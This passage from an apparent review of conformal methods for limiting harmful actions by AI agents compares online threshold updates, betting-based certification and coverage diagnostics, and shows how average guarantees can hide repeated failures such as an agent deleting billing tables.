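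The proof assumes that the mix of states stays the same, but an agent's actions can change it within an episode. Treating the whole episode as a single action can avoid this problem, but the probability ratios of successive steps then multiply. If a new policy is 1.05 times as likely as the old policy to take each of 100 recorded steps, it is 132 times as likely to produce the whole episode. With weights that large, a few episodes dominate the estimate.

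Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on a learner that chose its own training examples from three datasets, with choices outside a permitted region limited to 20%. The method met this limit and the learner's prediction error still fell, in some cases below that of an unconstrained learner. They then had a small language model propose sequences in a simulated molecule design task. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control kept the infeasible rate near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. However, infeasible proposals in a simulation cause no harm, and results at a 60% limit give little evidence of how the method would behave at the 1% or 5% that a database operator might want.

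As Prinster and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantee is also an average over states, so all the harmful deletions in the example could be of billing tables.

### Correcting the threshold after each outcome

Another approach drops the calibration set and corrects the threshold as outcomes arrive. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use the update

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(α − Lₜ),

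where Lₜ is the loss at step t and η is a fixed step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful action lowers the database agent's threshold by 0.095, and any other step raises it by 0.005.

The guarantee needs no exchangeability and allows actions to influence later states in any way. It assumes only that caution works eventually: there is a level τ_safe such that whenever the threshold stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most α. (A moving robot may need several steps to get out of danger, so K can exceed 1.) Then, from step K onwards, the average loss over the first t steps is at most

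α + ((τ₁ − τ_safe)/η + K) / t.

Adding up the updates shows that the average loss over t steps equals α + (τ₁ − τₜ₊₁)/(ηt). The assumption bounds this average by keeping the threshold from falling more than Kη below τ_safe. For the database agent, K is 1, and τ_safe is 0 because the agent defers on everything at that threshold. With τ₁ = 0.5, the bound is 0.05 + 6/t, so the number of harmful actions never exceeds 5% of the steps so far by more than six.

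A larger step size η shrinks that excess but makes the threshold fluctuate more. In a simulation with recorded pedestrian movements, Lekeufack and colleagues adjusted how strongly a robot avoided people. At every step size they tested, the robot crossed the scene faster than with an earlier method that calibrates prediction sets. But at very small step sizes, it adapted too slowly and collided with people.

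### Certifying thresholds while the model changes

A guarantee on the long-run average error may take hold too late for an operator who has promised to keep errors below a limit from the start. The average also counts deferred steps as successes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead limits the share of errors among released answers at every point in time. Its example is a hospital that retrains its medical question-answering model every week. An automatic checker marks every answer right or wrong, including those the system withholds.

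The method tests 15 candidate thresholds at once, with an imaginary bettor for each. Each bettor starts with wealth 1 and stakes a fraction s of it before every answer that the threshold would release. A right answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + sα, and a wrong one by 1 − s(1 − α). If the error rate at that threshold is α or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 300 is at most 1/300. This bound, Ville's inequality, holds even when each answer depends on everything that came before. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying any of the 15 thresholds to at most 5%, the system certifies a threshold only once its bettor's wealth reaches 300. It uses the largest certified threshold and releases no answers until it has certified one.

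Khosravi and Huo's rule raises the stake as the observed error rate falls further below α. With no errors, certification under this rule takes about 95 answers at α = 20% and about 2,060 at α = 5%. They reduced the number of answers needed by placing the first bets on calibration data.

The theorem covers all times at once. With high probability, the share of errors among N released answers never exceeds α plus a term of order 1/√N and an allowance for drift. The theorem doesn't give the constants. If they were 1, the second term would still be about 7 percentage points after 1,000 answers. The proof also assumes that stricter thresholds are never riskier and that a threshold, once safe, stays safe. Retraining can break the second assumption. A variant discards all certificates at set intervals, which loses 100 to 400 answers each time.

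In 480 simulated streams on eight benchmarks, with error limits between 5% and 30%, the running error rate never exceeded the limit. Khosravi and Huo then retrained models between rounds in five live tests, with limits of 15% to 40%. The system released at least half of its answers and again stayed within the limits. However, they lengthened these streams by replaying the answers in shuffled order, which removes much of the drift that retraining causes.

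A harder test arranged the questions in unfavourable orders, in 16 settings.

| Method | Settings with a violation | Settings with nothing released | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal selective acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Adaptive conformal inference (long-run average) | 15 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Release everything | 16 | 0 | 25.3% |

The table shows that Khosravi and Huo's method released no answers in nine settings, although they describe it as the only one that kept within the limit and still released answers in every setting. The 3.2% average error rate counts those nine settings as error-free, and the average over the other seven is about 7%.

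### Repeated failure inside a safe average

Both online methods can meet their limits while repeatedly failing in the same way. Suppose 4% of an agent's proposals would delete billing tables, all of these would cause harm, and everything else is harmless. At α = 5%, the update by Lekeufack and colleagues raises the threshold by more than it lowers it, on average, until the agent runs every proposal. From then on it deletes every billing table it proposes to delete, and the long-run harm rate is 4%. With enough data, conformal selective acting would also certify the threshold that releases every action, because the error rate among released actions is 4%.

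Suppose billing deletions make up 10% of proposals, are always harmful, and get the same risk score as the rest. The first method's threshold then moves above and below that score, so the agent acts about half the time. It lets through half the billing deletions and defers on half the harmless proposals. Average harm settles at exactly 5%, although the method hasn't learned to avoid billing deletions.

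This happens because the correction depends on the size of the loss, not on where it occurred. Localized adaptive risk control uses the location, but its worst-case guarantee is weaker. Even when the measure is distance from danger, the average can meet its target despite a failure. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot aims to stay at least two metres from the nearest person *on average*. A robot that stays four metres away for 99 steps and hits someone on the hundredth meets that target, with an average distance of 3.96 metres.

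## How can one check whether a local threshold works?

An operator can find repeated failures, like those on billing tables, by running the calibrated system on a *test set* and seeing where the errors occur. The test set contains cases with known outcomes that were not used in training or calibration. The operator is then checking the thresholds actually in use, whereas most of the guarantees hold on average over calibration sets.

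A test set can't show coverage at a single state. When states are continuous, each one appears at most once in the test set, and its one outcome is either in the prediction set or not, so the observed coverage there is 100% or 0% whatever the true coverage is. In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) can calculate the exact coverage of every interval in their simulations because they know the distribution of the noise. With real data, every check averages over some region of states.

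More data doesn't remove the problem. A prediction set either covers the outcome or doesn't, so checking its coverage at a given state means estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that, for continuous states, a confidence interval for such a probability can't shrink to zero width if it has to be valid for every distribution. When states can repeat, *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that these intervals can shrink only if the number of distinct states is well below n², where n is the number of cases. At roughly that point, many pairs of cases begin to share a state.

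### How bad does the worst region look by chance?

A region can show low coverage by chance even when the threshold works. Suppose coverage is exactly 95% at every state, and a region contains 50 test cases. The measured coverage then has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 50), or 3.1 percentage points, and the chance of six or more errors (coverage of 88% or less) is 3.8%. If the operator checks 100 separate regions of this size, the chance that at least one has six or more errors is 98%. The worst region will typically have measured coverage of about 86%, an error rate nearly three times the tolerated 5%.

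Reducing the standard deviation to one percentage point takes 475 cases per region. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) also recommends hundreds of cases per group for percent-level precision.

One remedy is to find the worst region in one part of the test set and measure its coverage again in another part. The new cases had no influence on the choice of region, so this is one test instead of 100. With 50 new cases and an alarm at six or more errors, the false alarm rate is 3.8%. If the region's true coverage is 85%, the alarm goes off 78% of the time. But the second measurement helps only if the first one picked out a region where coverage really is too low.

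The operator can instead correct for the number of comparisons. Allowing each of the 100 regions a 0.05% chance of a false alarm keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The alarm then requires ten errors in 50 cases, and a region with 85% coverage sets it off only 21% of the time.

This correction is stricter than necessary when regions overlap and share many cases. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead. They repeatedly sample from the test set with replacement and, for each sample, record the largest deviation in coverage across all regions, scaled for region size. The 95th percentile of these maxima determines how much to subtract from each region's measured coverage, with more subtracted for smaller regions.

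In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 5, the target coverage is 90%, and there are 4,000 cases. They examined 1,275 overlapping intervals and concluded with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of large samples.

An operator who repeats a check every week also needs to correct for the repetition. *Bet on Features* (2026) describes tests of quantile forecasts that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. The tests work much like the imaginary bettors in conformal selective acting, and their power depends on which features the auditor monitors.

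### Coverage by fixed group

The simplest check is to fix groups in advance and report the coverage of each. If billing proposals were one of the groups, this check would expose the failure on billing tables. But it can't detect failures that cancel out within a group.

Researchers often cluster the states when there are no natural groups. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses ten clusters of about 750 test cases and reports the difference between the highest and lowest coverage. Even if coverage were 95% at every state, this difference would average about 2.4 points by chance.

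Some groupings are misleading. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that grouping cases by the size of their prediction sets reveals nothing when all the sets are the same size. Grouping by outcome can raise false alarms, because even ideal intervals miss the most extreme outcomes.

### The worst slab

*Worst-slab coverage*, from *Knowing what you know* (2020), searches for a bad group. A slab is the slice of the state space between two parallel planes. The search works as follows:

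1. Draw 1,000 random directions. Each direction assigns a weight to every feature.
2. For each direction, compute the weighted sum of the features for every test case and sort the cases by it.
3. Find the range of sums with the lowest coverage, among ranges that contain at least a set share of the cases, such as 10%.
4. Report the lowest coverage over all directions.

The result is the minimum of many noisy rates, so it is too low on average. Braun and colleagues showed this by simulating coverage as a coin flip unrelated to the features, so that no slab was truly worse than another. The worst slab still appeared to fall short of the target, and the apparent shortfall grew with the number of features.

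*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) therefore finds the slab on, for example, 25% of the test cases and measures its coverage on the other 75%. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses half the test cases for the search and half for the measurement. If coverage matches the target at every state, the measured coverage also matches it on average, whichever slab the search picks.

Splitting the data reduces false alarms but can miss real failures. If the search uses 25% of 1,500 test cases, it has 375, and the smallest slabs contain only 38 of them. The search may then pick a slab that looks bad by chance, and the second measurement of that slab will look normal even if there is a real failure elsewhere.

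High dimension makes the search even harder. With 400 uncorrelated features, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a correlation of only about 0.17 with any given feature, so slabs in that direction barely separate high values of the feature from low ones. A slab large enough to be included in the search can also hide a small dangerous region, just as a large ball can.

### A model that predicts the errors

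Braun and colleagues propose training a classifier to predict from the state whether the prediction set covers the outcome. If coverage is the same at every state, no classifier can do better on new cases than a constant prediction of 1 − α.

Their recommended measure estimates the average distance between coverage at a state and the target. For each test case, a classifier trained on other test cases predicts whether coverage there is below or above 1 − α. The measure is

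(share predicted below) × (target − observed coverage there) + (share predicted above) × (observed coverage there − target).

This amounts to checking two learned groups, so it is much less noisy than searching through thousands of slabs. On average the estimate can't exceed the true distance, so a clearly positive result is evidence of a real failure. A result near zero may only mean that the classifier was too weak. On eight large datasets, a simple partition of the states recovered on average 34% of the largest gap found by any method, compared with 69% to 73% for the better classifiers.

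Zhou and colleagues also train a model to predict coverage, but they average the distance between the *predicted* coverage and the target. Noise in the predictions can therefore create a gap where none exists. In simulations, their ranking of nine interval methods mostly agreed with the true ranking, except when they used a linear model for a nonlinear pattern of errors. They recommend at least about 800 cases.

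On bicycle-rental data, Zhou and colleagues found that a single threshold on the plain prediction error gave close to 90% coverage overall but too little during commuting hours. Scores based on predicted quantiles reduced the problem. On nine real datasets, the model's predicted coverage was typically within one percentage point of the observed coverage. However, a model that predicted the overall average for every case would also pass that check.

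Theory gives a reason not to read much into a failed search. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) prove that predicting a model's loss better than the model's own estimate is essentially as hard as finding groups where its probabilities are miscalibrated. Rare groups are especially hard to find. If 0.5% of proposals belong to a group of harmful commands, a test set of 1,500 contains about seven or eight of them, and even perfect detection would add only about half a percentage point to the average gap.

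A classifier can detect only failures related to the features it receives. The check for missing information in the act-or-defer study has the same limit.

### Comparing the checks where the truth is known

Braun and colleagues compared the checks on simulated cases with eight features, of which only the first affected the noise. They tested a single conformal threshold, which gives intervals of equal length, and ideal intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every state. The table shows the results with 1,500 test cases.

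| Check | Single threshold | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Average distance over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage, without a separate test set | 74% | 79% |
| Classifier-based estimate of the average distance | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The clusters missed the failure, probably because each covered a wide range of the first feature, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The worst slab looked bad in both cases, and only the classifier clearly distinguished the two. The test suited the classifier, since the failure affected most states and followed a simple pattern in one feature.

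### The November 2026 bounds

Marginal coverage alone limits how many states can have poor coverage. Nicolo Colombo works out such limits in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, published in November 2026. If the average error rate is at most α, Markov's inequality implies that coverage is at least 1 − α/δ at all but a fraction δ of states, weighted by how often they occur. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, coverage is at least 50% at nine out of ten states. The bound gives no guarantee for the remaining tenth and doesn't identify which states are in it, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems.

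A second bound uses the variance V of coverage between states. By Cantelli's inequality, coverage is at least

1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ)

at all but a share δ of states. If V is 0.01, this gives 65% in the same example. Without an estimate of V, one has to assume its largest possible value, α(1 − α), and the second bound is then never better than the first.

Colombo estimates V with nearest neighbours. For each evaluation case, he computes the share of its k nearest held-out cases whose prediction sets contained the true outcome, and takes the variance of these shares. He compares several conformal methods on four datasets with a 95% coverage target. The table shows the results for a single threshold and a locally weighted one.

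| Dataset | Average coverage, single | Average coverage, local | Estimated V, single | Estimated V, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in US communities | 95.2% | 93.9% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Noise from aircraft wings | 95.1% | 94.1% | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forest cover types | 94.5% | 93.8% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The local threshold had lower average coverage on every dataset. The estimates of V don't show that it made coverage more even, but they are mostly noise. Colombo sets k, the number of neighbours, to the logarithm of the sample size, rounded down, which gives five for the crime data, with about 250 held-out cases. Even if coverage were 95% everywhere, the share of neighbours covered would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 / 5, or 0.0095, which is about what he reports.

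The theorem for estimated variances allows for errors in the estimated coverages, but the experiments assume there are none. With δ = 0.1 and an estimated V of 0.01, allowing for errors of up to five percentage points at each state would make the bound negative. Coverage estimates from five neighbours are typically off by about ten points.

### Estimating the risk directly

An operator could also skip the threshold and estimate r(x, a) itself. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study this for any loss. Each input has only one observed loss, but that loss equals the conditional risk on average, so an ordinary regression of losses on inputs can estimate it. For the database agent, this means fitting a model to the harm labels and acting when the estimated risk is at most α. (The regression should minimise squared or logarithmic error. With absolute error,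 the best estimate is zero wherever the true risk is below 50%.)

When the model being judged is a classifier, one can also estimate the probability of each class and use these probabilities to compute the expected loss of the classifier's answer. Vasilyev and colleagues compared this method with regression on CIFAR-10. For a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best probability-based estimate had an average error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best regression. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards, a standard way to improve calibration, raised the error from 0.28 to 1.71.

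Direct estimation targets the quantity the operator wants and uses all the data, but it lacks the distribution-free guarantee. The error bounds of Vasilyev and colleagues apply to averages over inputs, and the argument for the probability-based method depends on the model class containing the true probabilities. The operator also can't give each estimate a precise confidence interval without further assumptions, because the 2020 theorem on yes-or-no outcomes applies to harm.

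*Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) restores part of the guarantee by estimating the whole distribution of the loss at each input and then using conformal calibration to turn it into an upper limit. The system accepts a prediction only if this limit is within a chosen tolerance. The probability that it accepts a prediction *and* the loss exceeds the tolerance is then at most α, for any data distribution. This probability is again an average over all cases. At a single input, the limit approaches the right coverage only as the calibration set grows and the estimated loss distribution becomes accurate there.
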